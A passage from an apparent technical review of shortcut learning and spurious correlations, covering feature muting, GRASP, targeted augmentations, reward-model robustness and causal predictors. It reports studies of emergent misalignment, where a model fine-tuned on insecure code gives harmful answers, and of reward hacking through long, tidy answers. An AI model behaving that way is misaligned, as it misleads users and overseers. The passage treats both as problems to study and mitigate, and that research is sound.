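Linear subtraction should work here because a telephone line filters the sound, which adds an approximately constant amount to the features that these systems use. Vesnicer and Mihelič also argue that the effects of the line must occupy only a few dimensions, because otherwise a change of telephone could make one speaker's features match another's. When a laboratory applies two dyes, their optical densities also add up, but a deep network transforms the picture through many non-linear layers, so the stain may not shift the representation by the same vector for every patch.

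Real recordings have the advantage over artificial edits that they cannot be unrealistic. But they capture every difference between one person's sessions, such as ageing, illness and mood, as well as the change of telephone. In pathology, the closest equivalent would be the matched PLISM slides.

The two methods also replace the removed component with different values. Vesnicer and Mihelič subtract the average over all speakers before projecting, so the component ends up at its average value. TACT sets it to zero, which can favour one class over another for every input if the component's average is far from zero.

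### Directions from labelled shortcuts

Someone who already knows the shortcut can look for it without editing any inputs. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to do this with images that people have labeled for whether they contain the shortcut.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a longer list of numbers, or units, most of them close to zero, and then reconstructs the original from that list. Each unit is meant to stand for one recognisable feature. Unlike principal components, the units' directions need not be perpendicular. Ahsan and colleagues computed each unit's correlation with the presence of the shortcut, set the 1 per cent of units with the highest correlations to zero, and passed the reconstructed representation to the original linear head.

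They used equal numbers of marked images from each of four groups. This matters because the method relies on correlation. If most marked images with water backgrounds had shown waterbirds, units that respond to waterbirds would also have correlated with water.

The tests used Waterbirds and ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs. In ISIC, coloured bandages appear in half of the benign images and 0.5 per cent of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn to treat a bandage as a sign that a lesion is benign. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of muting with that of last-layer retraining on the same marked images.

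| | No correction | Muting, 25 images per group | New head, 25 per group | Muting, 200 per group | New head, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ISIC, ResNet-50** | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| **ISIC, AlexNet** | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| **Waterbirds, ResNet-50** | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| **Waterbirds, AlexNet** | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

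With ResNet-50, muting needed very few marked images, and adding more made almost no difference. It even worked when all the marked images came from one class. With 50 images of benign lesions, half of them showing bandages, worst-group accuracy on ISIC was 74.3 per cent. Muting only requires identifying the bandages, whereas a new head must be trained to recognise malignant lesions from the marked images.

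The results were weaker with AlexNet, an older network. On Waterbirds, a new head did better at every number of marked images. The shortcut may be harder to separate in AlexNet's representation. All these figures come from test sets with 100 images per group, so a worst-group accuracy of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 4 points.

Ahsan and colleagues muted progressively more units, and accuracy on Waterbirds barely changed until they had muted over 70 per cent. They take this as evidence that the shortcut and causal features are cleanly separate. It could also mean that most units have little influence on the prediction.

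### Directions from fine-tuning

Finding a non-causal direction is harder without either an augmentation or examples of the shortcut. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) attempt this for language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. Their best-known case is a model that learns to write insecure code and also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. The dataset's creators asked for code in which a malicious programmer hides flaws, so every example combines the task with a malicious persona. The persona is the non-causal feature, and the instructions used to create the dataset are the common cause.

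The method, GRASP, trains the model twice. The first time, it trains as usual and records the change Δ*W* in each weight matrix. It then finds the unit vectors *u* and *v* that describe the largest single component of Δ*W*, which responds to the direction *v* in the layer's input and writes along *u* in its output. The second time, it starts again from the original model and removes that component from every gradient *g*:

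*g* ← *g* − (*u*<sup>T</sup>*gv*)*uv*<sup>T</sup>.

Trimming deletes a direction from the representation, along with any useful information that direction carries. GRASP leaves the representation alone and only keeps the model from learning to depend more on the direction. In a classifier of wild animals, GRASP would preserve the network's existing information about savanna while preventing new training data from strengthening the link between savanna and elephants.

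The largest component is the spurious one only if the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task spreads its effect over many directions, and the persona's effect is much larger than the task's. If the persona's effect is *R* times as large as the task's, and the task's effect spreads evenly over *r* directions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the match between the directions found and the true ones is at least 1 − 2/(*R*√*r*), where 1 is a perfect match. With *R* = 5 and *r* = 25, the bound is 0.92. With *R* = 1 and *r* = 4, it is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

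In the insecure-code experiment, ordinary training made 59.1 per cent of answers to general questions misaligned, or 4.0 per cent by a stricter count that excluded incoherent answers. GRASP reduced both figures to zero. The model still wrote insecure code, as the task required, in 92.3 per cent of tests, compared with 93.9 per cent after ordinary training.

An experiment that trained models on bad medical advice compared GRASP with deleting the same direction when the model is in use. After ordinary training, 2.7 per cent of answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.5 per cent for GRASP and 0.3 per cent for deletion. But deletion also made the model worse at the medical task, where its answers scored 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 5 for following the style of the training examples, while GRASP and ordinary training both scored 2.28. This supports the argument that a direction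 can carry useful information as well as a spurious correlation.

The third experiment used real posts about personal finance, 70 per cent of them right-leaning. Ordinary training raised the probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions from 0.34 to 0.47, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.40. The quality of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary training and to 0.99 with GRASP. Because both made the advice worse, the experiment was a weak test of whether GRASP preserves what a model learns from useful training.

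Lin and colleagues' theorem, that training inputs and labels alone cannot determine which features are causal, still applies. GRASP therefore adds an assumption, that the spurious feature is the one least expected under the pretrained model. A hospital's stain could fit that description if it were new to the network, but so could a rare kind of tumour with a very consistent appearance, in which case GRASP would suppress the causal feature. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the directions and using subject knowledge to decide whether to remove them.

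## Trials of training with targeted augmentations

Perturbation tests and trimming both start with a classifier that has already learned its shortcuts, whereas a training trial changes what the classifier learns. Researchers train otherwise identical models with and without an augmentation, then compare them on domains absent from training. If random stain changes during training raise accuracy at a new hospital, the classifier trained without them probably depended on the stain and made errors there as a result.

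The inference is indirect, because an augmentation also gives the network more varied training data, which makes individual examples harder to memorise. Generic augmentations, which alter the images but not the suspected feature, show how much variety alone contributes. Accuracy on familiar domains also helps separate the two effects, because memorising less should raise accuracy everywhere, while relying less on a shortcut should raise it mainly in new domains and may lower it in familiar ones.

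### Tumours, camera traps and bird calls

Much of the later work builds on a trial by Gao and colleagues. They used stain jitter for Camelyon17 and pasted animals onto other backgrounds for iWildCam. For BirdCalls, they cut each call out of its recording, pasted it onto another training recording from the same region, and jittered the colours of the spectrogram. They compared these targeted augmentations with generic ones and with methods that train a network to represent all domains alike.

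| New domains | Best competing method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Camelyon17 (accuracy)** | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| **iWildCam (macro F1)** | 33.3% | 36.5% |
| **BirdCalls (macro F1)** | 31.8% | 37.8% |

(The Camelyon17 figures for TACT come from a different network and are not comparable with these.)

Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that when many iWildCam models are plotted by their scores at familiar and new cameras, the points lie close to a straight line. Generic augmentations moved a model along that line. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds moved it above the line, so it did better at new cameras than its score at familiar ones would predict. One would expect this if the model had stopped relying on a shortcut. But scores in familiar domains also rose, so some of the improvement probably came from the added variety alone.

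In an ablation, the researchers tested whether the new background needs to suit the animal. One version used backgrounds from all training cameras, or from recordings in every region. The targeted version used only backgrounds from cameras that had photographed the same species, or from recordings in the same region.

| Macro F1 | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | BirdCalls, familiar microphones | BirdCalls, new microphones |
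|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No augmentation** | 46.5% | 30.2% | 70.0% | 27.8% |
| **Any background** | 47.1% | 34.7% | 76.0% | 33.7% |
| **Matched background** | 50.2% | 36.5% | 75.6% | 37.8% |

Randomising the habitat along with the other domain-dependent features lowered performance by 1.8 points at new cameras and 4.1 points at new microphones. This supports the claim that habitat is a robust domain-dependent feature and agrees with the theorems in which targeted augmentation outperforms randomising all domain-dependent features.

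For iWildCam, the matched version of the augmentation uses the label to choose the background, while another version draws backgrounds from all cameras regardless of the label. The second version gained 4.5 points, compared with 6.3 for the matched version, so most of the benefit didn't require the label. Matching also has a drawback for rare species, because a species photographed by only one training camera always appears against that camera's background.

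The augmentations helped less when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, a network with broad pretraining. Stain jitter raised its accuracy at the new hospital from 96.0 to 97.1 per cent, and matched backgrounds raised its macro F1 at new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5 per cent. CLIP without stain jitter was more accurate on the slides than the smaller network with it, but the jitter still removed over a quarter of CLIP's errors.

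### Gains with other causes

A gain from varying a feature does not always prove that the feature was spurious, but Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) draw that inference about ImageNet in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*. They trained 39 networks on 100 of its classes, each with a different augmentation, and tested them on 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and noisy photographs. A network without augmentation averaged 38.9 per cent. Shifting the training images sideways raised this to 42.8 per cent, and the researchers conclude from this that objects in ImageNet are usually in the centre.

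That may be true, but each augmented training set was twice as large as the original, and the extra examples may have helped in general. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 89.1 to 92.2 per cent, which fits that explanation. Extra examples did not always help, though, since the network trained with a wavy distortion scored 3.5 points below the one trained without augmentation.

Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) give a more direct counterexample in *Feature Dropout*. They overlaid handwritten digits on small photographs and trained a network without labels to match altered versions of the same picture. A second network, trained to produce alterations that made this matching as hard as possible, learned to scribble over the digits. Compared with standard augmentations, this improved later recognition of the photographed objects from 58.8 to 69.3 per cent and of the digits from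 86.7 to 94.3 per cent. Digit recognition improved even though the digit is the causal feature in that task and the augmentation sometimes destroyed it.

Their explanation is that hiding an easy feature some of the time pushes the network to learn others. These networks learned without labels, so the result applies less directly to Gao and colleagues' classifiers. It still shows that a gain from varying a feature isn't enough to establish that the feature is non-causal.

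### Unlabelled images from the new domain

A new hospital often has plenty of images but few labels. In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) combined targeted augmentation with contrastive pretraining, in which a network learns to represent two altered versions of the same unlabelled image similarly and different images differently. On Camelyon17, pretraining alone raised accuracy on new hospitals' slides from 65.2 to 91.4 per cent, but on iWildCam it raised macro F1 only from 30.4 to 31.2 per cent.

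To explain the difference, they measured how much groups of augmented images overlap, using the error rate of a classifier trained to tell two groups apart. In theory, pretraining transfers well if images that share either a class or a domain overlap more than images that share neither. This condition holds in Camelyon17, where the overlap was 0.160 for the same class at different hospitals, 0.198 for different classes at the same hospital, and 0.152 for images that shared neither. It narrowly fails in iWildCam, where the overlap was 0.071 for different species at the same camera and 0.076 for images that shared neither.

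Connect Later adds the targeted augmentation after pretraining, when the network is fine-tuned on labelled examples. This improved on the best previous results by 1.1 points on Camelyon17 and 0.9 on iWildCam. The Camelyon17 gain is small compared with the 26 points from pretraining, which didn't require anyone to identify the stain as a problem.

Qu and Xie also applied the method to astronomy, where experts can label only nearby, bright objects. Their augmentation calculates how a labelled object would look if it were farther away. It raised accuracy in classifying objects, including types of supernova, by 3 points over the previous best. On a second task, estimating an object's redshift, the method did 11 per cent better than the best alternative. Moving an object farther away changes its redshift, so the augmented example needs a new label for that task.

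### Mixing amplitudes and mixing pixels

In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid designing a new augmentation for each dataset. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude of each wave is its strength, and the phase gives its position. Phase carries most of the information about outlines, while amplitude carries much of the colour and contrast. For instance, the amplitude at frequency zero is proportional to a colour channel's average brightness.

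The method mixes the amplitudes of a labelled image *x*<sub>1</sub> with those of an image *x*<sub>2</sub> from another domain,

*A* = (1 − λ)*A*<sub>1</sub> + λ*A*<sub>2</sub>,

and combines the result with the phase of *x*<sub>1</sub> to produce an image *x<sub>f</sub>*. It then blends in some ordinary pixels:

*x̂* = (1 − λ<sub>2</sub>)*x<sub>f</sub>* + λ<sub>2</sub>[(1 − λ<sub>1</sub>)*x*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>].

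The augmented image keeps the label of *x*<sub>1</sub>. All versions in the table start from the same kind of contrastive pretraining. Galaxy10 contains galaxy images from two telescopes.

| | Camelyon17, familiar | Camelyon17, new | iWildCam, new | BirdCalls, new | Galaxy10, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mixing** | 92.3% | 91.4% | 31.2% | 30.1% | 49.5% |
| **Pixels only** | 87.5% | 69.8% | 29.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% |
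| **Amplitudes only** | 98.5% | 95.3% | 34.2% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| **Both** | 98.7% | 96.3% | 36.3% | 38.3% | 62.3% |

Pixel mixing alone reduced accuracy at the new hospital by more than 21 points. Laying one patch of tissue over another blurs the outlines of both sets of cells, so the classifier loses causal evidence. Gao and colleagues had also found that some mixing augmentations lowered accuracy, and suggested the same reason. Accuracy fell much less on slides from the training hospitals, which fits the earlier calculation in which noise in a causal feature shifts weight onto a non-causal one. When the cells are blurred, the classifier may depend more on the stain, which still helps at those hospitals.

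The combined version limits the damage by using less of the second picture. If λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are both 0.3, *x*<sub>2</sub> directly supplies 9 per cent of the final pixel values, compared with 30 per cent if the method mixes only pixels at the same λ<sub>1</sub>. Wang and colleagues found that moderate ratios worked best and that the right setting still required tuning.

Pretraining accounts for most of the difference between their 96.3 per cent and the 90.5 per cent that Gao and colleagues achieved with stain jitter. The method also assumes that causal information lies mainly in the phase. This suits tumours and galaxies, whose classes depend on shape, but would suit the strawberries in earlier sections poorly. Amplitude mixing changes colour, contrast and texture together, so it is hard to tell from its success which of them was the shortcut.

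Wang and colleagues explain the gains with overlap ratios like Qu and Xie's, assuming that accuracy in a new domain increases with two of them. The first ratio divides the overlap between images of the same class in different domains by the overlap between images that differ in both class and domain. The second has the same denominator, but its numerator is the overlap between images of different classes in the same domain. Their method raises the first ratio on Camelyon17 from 7.5 to 40. Stain jitter also improves accuracy considerably, but it lowers the first ratio from 7.5 to 7.25 and the second from 94.5 to 29. The ratios therefore may not reliably predict which augmentations will work.

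### Training on restained and rescanned tissue

Jitter only imitates differences between laboratories. Two projects in 2026 fine-tuned pathology foundation models to make them less sensitive to the real differences. The first, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, appeared in July and reports that fine-tuning raised the average PathoROB robustness index of ten models. It also reports that the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and that the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

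Fine-tuning greatly changed the representations in one model, Phikon-v2. The researchers grouped lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals by how similar their representations were, then scored how well the groups matched the hospital or the diagnosis. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Before fine-tuning, the groups scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for diagnosis. Afterwards, they scored 0.01 and 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied data for the fine-tuning.

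As of September 2026, that paper did not report what data or training objective produced these gains, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out. This second paper, from November, introduces SPECTRA, an openly documented method that uses the matched PLISM slides. The slides cover 13 staining procedures and seven scanners, and training uses the 50 combinations of ten of the stains and five of the scanners.

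At each step, SPECTRA takes 900 locations in the tissue under two of these combinations. For each patch under the first, the network has to find the matching patch among all 900 under the second. Leaving aside some reweighting, the loss for patch *i* is

−log [exp(*s<sub>ii</sub>*/0.07) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>ij</sub>*/0.07)],

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity between patch *i* and candidate *j*. If the right match has a similarity of 0.9 and the other 899 have 0.5, the fraction in brackets is only 0.25. If the others have 0.3, it is 0.85. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising either is no help. The network has to use the tissue.

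Training adjusts small added modules with less than 5 per cent as many parameters as the model. Across the seven foundation models tested, the average robustness index rose by between 0.05 and 0.37, but this overstates the benefit, because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. The other tests are more independent. On 38 slide-level tasks from a different collection of tumours, the average AUC rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038. The average correlation with measured gene activity rose by 0.002 to 0.017.

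After fine-tuning, confidence estimates became less accurate for four of the seven models. On one classification task based on TCGA, the public tumour collection, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Each site code in TCGA stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the source can use it to predict the cancer type. The fall could mean that the fine-tuned models had stopped using this shortcut, or that they had lost useful biological information. The experiments can't distinguish the two explanations, but testing the models on the same cancers at hospitals outside TCGA would help.

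Fine-tuning may teach the network to ignore real differences in tissue. Scanning a section twice records the same cells, but staining it in two ways requires neighbouring sections, whose cells differ slightly, and the training treats them as identical. The trial also compares the fine-tuned models with untouched ones, but not with models fine-tuned for equally long on a single stain and scanner, so the improvement in slide-level tasks might come partly from the extra training.

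### Scoring a language model's answers

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a classifier that scores answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. If its scores for the two answers are *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the usual formula gives the first a probability σ(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>) of being better, where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>). Better answers in the training data are often longer or more neatly formatted, so the reward model may learn to score length and formatting instead of content. The language model can then earn high scores by writing long, tidy answers.

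*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Crome, a method that adds two kinds of artificial pairs. To make a causal pair, a large language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The label records which version is better. This reverses the usual procedure, since the edit deliberately changes a causal feature and therefore the label.

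Such rewrites may also change a non-causal feature. A clearer answer may be longer, for example, so causal pairs alone could strengthen the link between length and quality. Crome therefore makes neutral pairs by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question and labelling the result a tie. Neither answer is relevant, so any remaining difference in length or style should not affect the score. With Δ = *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>, the loss for a tie is

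−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

Its minimum is 0.69, at Δ = 0, and it rises to 1.13 when the scores differ by 2. Nobody has to list the non-causal features in advance.

The table shows how accurately reward models built on Gemma-2-9B pick the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test. RRM is an earlier method that also augments the training pairs.

| | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
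| **Chat** | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| **Difficult chat** | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| **Safety** | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| **Reasoning** | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| **Average** | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. Crome scored slightly lower than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six comparisons, and lower on difficult chat in three.

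Only part of these gains comes from removing shortcuts. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a more capable model, generated the causal pairs, so training on them also taught the reward model what makes an answer accurate or safe. When the much smaller Gemma-3-27B generated them instead, Crome averaged 85.2 per cent. The neutral pairs provide cleaner evidence about shortcuts. Srivastava and colleagues tried several ways of making them, and every version did better than causal pairs alone.

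A reward model might learn to score irrelevant answers equally and still favour long answers to relevant questions. A test with reworded inputs partly addresses this concern. Crome was more accurate than its competitors under 21 of the test's 23 meaning-preserving changes, which include paraphrases and irrelevant comments. But its accuracy still fell by 19.8 per cent relative to the original test, compared with 21.5 per cent for RRM, so much of its lead on reworded inputs was already present on the originals.

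### When suppressing one shortcut strengthens another

All these trials mainly measure reliance on the shortcut that the augmentation targets, but images can contain several shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found a new one in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered the overall accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. CLIP models also used the watermark, though less.

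UrbanCars is a dataset for studying two shortcuts, the background and a second object, under controlled conditions. Each picture shows a city or country car against a background, with a second object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car's class in 95 per cent of training pictures, independently of each other. The table gives accuracy on the usual mixture of pictures, and the change when the background, the object or both match the wrong class.

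| Training | Usual mixture | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| **CutMix** | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| **CF+F, a targeted augmentation** | 96.8% | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| **Group DRO, background labels only** | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| **Group DRO, object labels only** | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
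| **Last Layer Ensemble** | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CutMix nearly tripled the loss from misleading backgrounds, and group DRO made the unlabelled shortcut worse in both versions. The case against the targeted augmentation is weaker, because with it the loss from backgrounds grew by less than a point and the loss when both shortcuts misled shrank by 50 points.

Li and colleagues trained only the last layer on ImageNet, with augmentations aimed at watermarks, textures or backgrounds. The texture augmentation repaints pictures in other styles, which can make a watermark stand out more.

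| | Accuracy lost to the watermark | Accuracy gained on cartons | Accuracy lost to altered texture | Accuracy lost to altered background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| **Watermark augmentation** | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| **Texture augmentation** | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| **Background augmentation** | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| **All three, one layer** | 6.7 | 18 | 66.8 | 5.1 |
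| **All three, Last Layer Ensemble** | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each augmentation reduced reliance on the feature it targeted, and the side effects here were small. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three pictures. UrbanCars provides much better evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each augmentation. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture most resembles, and that estimate sets how much each layer contributes to the prediction. But a single layer trained with all three augmentations also improved on standard training in every column, so covering all the known shortcuts accounts for much of the benefit. The method still requires someone to know what the shortcuts are. *Navigating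 Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that a test for known shortcuts can't show whether a model has come to rely on others.

### Why some groups lose when the worst group gains

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a linear model in which the features are independent given the label. A feature that agrees with the label with probability *p* adds log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the score when it agrees and subtracts the same amount when it doesn't. The prediction is right if the score is positive. An augmentation that fully randomises a feature removes its contribution.

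Suppose the causal feature is 80 per cent reliable, the background 95 per cent and a watermark 90 per cent. They contribute 1.39, 2.94 and 2.20 respectively. The table gives the total for pictures in which the causal feature points to the right class.

| Features randomised in training | Only the background misleads | Only the watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | +0.64 | +2.13 | −3.76 |
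| **Watermark** | −1.56 | +4.33 | −1.56 |
| **Background** | +3.58 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| **Both** | +1.39 | +1.39 | +1.39 |

Without augmentation, the watermark helps the classifier correctly classify pictures with a misleading background. Randomising the watermark removes that help, so the classifier starts to get those pictures wrong, even if it gives the background no more weight than before. The lowest total in each row never falls as one randomises more features, and this holds generally in the model.

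Alavi tested targeted augmentations on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent on pictures where only the background was misleading. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5 per cent to 85.8 with watermark randomisation, 93.4 with background randomisation and 98.2 with both. The losses were much larger on pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. Randomising four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

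Worst-group accuracy alone would hide such losses, so Alavi recommends reporting every group. The linear model can't explain everything in the Whac-A-Mole study, since CutMix randomises neither shortcut and brightening a watermark changes the feature itself. *MiMu* (2025), a method for handling several shortcuts in transformers, also leaves open how the shortcuts interact.

### Edits that change the label

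An augmentation can do further damage if it occasionally alters the causal feature but keeps the old label. Alavi simulated this by pasting in a bird of the other class. When only the background was randomised, a 5 per cent rate of such mistakes reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. The watermark still agreed with the label in most of the faulty pictures, so the classifier could fit them better by relying on the watermark than on the bird.

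With both shortcuts randomised, the classifier tolerated more editing mistakes, but it eventually failed on the rarer class, waterbirds, which make up 21 per cent of the data. If a share δ of the edits swap the bird, waterbirds mislabelled "landbird" make up 0.79δ of the training set, and correctly labelled waterbirds make up 0.21(1 − δ). These shares are equal at δ = 0.21, and above that most pictures of waterbirds have the wrong label. In the experiment, the classifier began to predict "landbird" by default once δ reached about 0.2. Its overall accuracy would still be near 79 per cent, which would hide the complete failure on waterbirds.

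Alavi's remedy is to check a sample of edits before training. PEEL, a procedure built on this idea, uses a program to propose edits and keep those that change the classifier's score more than harmless edits do. An audit of a small sample then rejects any type of edit that too often changes the label. The audit caught the swapped birds in all 50 cases examined. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2 per cent with the audit and 85.6 per cent without it.

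Those results used exact edits, which were possible because the pictures were composites. Edits from generative models worked less well. Their worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the same dataset and 72.0 per cent on UrbanCars, compared with 94.1 per cent for exact edits. The generated edits seldom damaged the object, but only 14 to 43 per cent of the accepted ones changed the background to the other type. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, the procedure scored 42.8 per cent, slightly below standard training. In one run, the audit had rejected the edit that changed gender directly, leaving one involving beards and an irrelevant one.

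## Large comparisons of causal and non-causal predictors

A training trial tests an augmentation on a few datasets, often ones where researchers already suspected a shortcut. Researchers use larger comparisons to test whether relying on causal features generally improves results on new data. Some compare models given only causal features with models given every feature, across many prediction tasks. Others compare many models on one task to see whether those that do best on familiar data also do best on new data.

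In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine training algorithms on seven datasets, with three ways of choosing each algorithm's settings. No method designed for new domains systematically beat standard training. The methods may have failed to find causal features, so this result doesn't show that such features are useless. Vuong, Vo and colleagues argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) that with few training domains, nobody can verify that a representation is truly invariant.

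### Sixteen tasks with hand-sorted features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by judging for themselves which features were causal. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables with named columns, such as age or education, so they could consult published research and a medical practitioner about each column.

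They called a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences it. A broader set, "arguably causal", adds features whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs in both directions. Features that the outcome influences are anti-causal. In the diabetes task, where the domains are racial groups, four of the 25 features are causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set has 17, including obesity, which can influence diabetes but can also result from diabetes treatment. Six features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, are anti-causal.

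Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, choosing settings by accuracy on familiar domains.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in familiar and new domains, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Models with only causal features mostly predicted the commonest class | 7 of 16 |
| Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than models with causal features | 7 of 16 |
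| Adding anti-causal features to causal ones raised accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |
| Specialised causal training methods beat standard models with arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

The third row is the most surprising, because causal features are supposed to lose less accuracy when the data change, even if their accuracy starts lower. They lost less than the full set in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the most common class for every patient. Such a model loses accuracy only when the class frequencies change, so its stability has little value.

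Algorithms that try to discover causes from the data did not help. The best known, the PC algorithm, identified causes in only four of 14 tasks. One of its supposed causes of unemployment was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment.

### Why the causal features lost

The shifts in Nastl and Hardt's comparison may have been too mild for causal features to show an advantage. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in new domains only after a strong shift. They suggest that the real domains may be reweightings of one another, containing the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in every domain, the best predictor in one domain is the best in all of them, so there is no reason to discard non-causal features.

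Earlier clinical experiments fit this reply. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that specialised methods significantly outperformed standard training only when a planted correlation was extreme. In that case, standard training did worse than chance on data with the correlation reversed, but the specialised methods were still far behind a model trained without the planted correlation.

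Nastl and Hardt's sorting of features is also open to question. They sorted features by whether each one influences the outcome, but the definition of a causal feature in earlier sections also requires that influence to stay the same across domains. Some influences may not, and they cite evidence that smaller classes may improve teaching in Tennessee but do much less in California.

Nastl and Hardt found one exception, in the ASSISTments task, which is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. A few subsets of the features did better in the new domain than the full set. All of them left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, which certainly influences the answer. Nastl and Hardt could not explain this result, but it hardly supports causal predictors, since the feature worth removing was a cause.

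To check whether they had sorted any feature wrongly, they removed single causal features, added single features to the broader set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. ASSISTments was the only task where any subset clearly beat the full set. These checks make it unlikely that one misplaced feature explains the results, but are less informative for the largest tables. Two hospital tasks have 7,491 features, of which only five count as causal. A model with five features would probably do worse than one with thousands, whatever those features described, and 500 random subsets cover very few of the possible combinations.

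The results also may not carry over to images and sound. The designer of a table has already separated the features and left out most of the irrelevant ones. A slide image always includes the stain, and a network has to learn which pixels show cells. Nastl and Hardt limit their conclusion to tabular data and ask supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets where those methods succeed.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give another reason why standard training so often wins: a model restricted to invariant features may predict poorly where it is used. In their example, a skin cancer model could use only the causes of the disease, or also use a symptom that may or may not look the same in the new patients. If the symptom does look the same, leaving it out discards useful evidence.

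A few labelled examples from the new patients can be enough to choose the best candidate model. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in average squared error between the best candidate and the others. Large shifts tend to increase Δ, which makes the choice more important but reduces the number of examples needed to make it. If Δ is large enough and old-domain data is plentiful, the number of labelled examples needed to get within ε of the lowest possible error can fall from the order of *d*/ε to the order of *d*, where *d* is the number of features. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

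### Accuracy on the line

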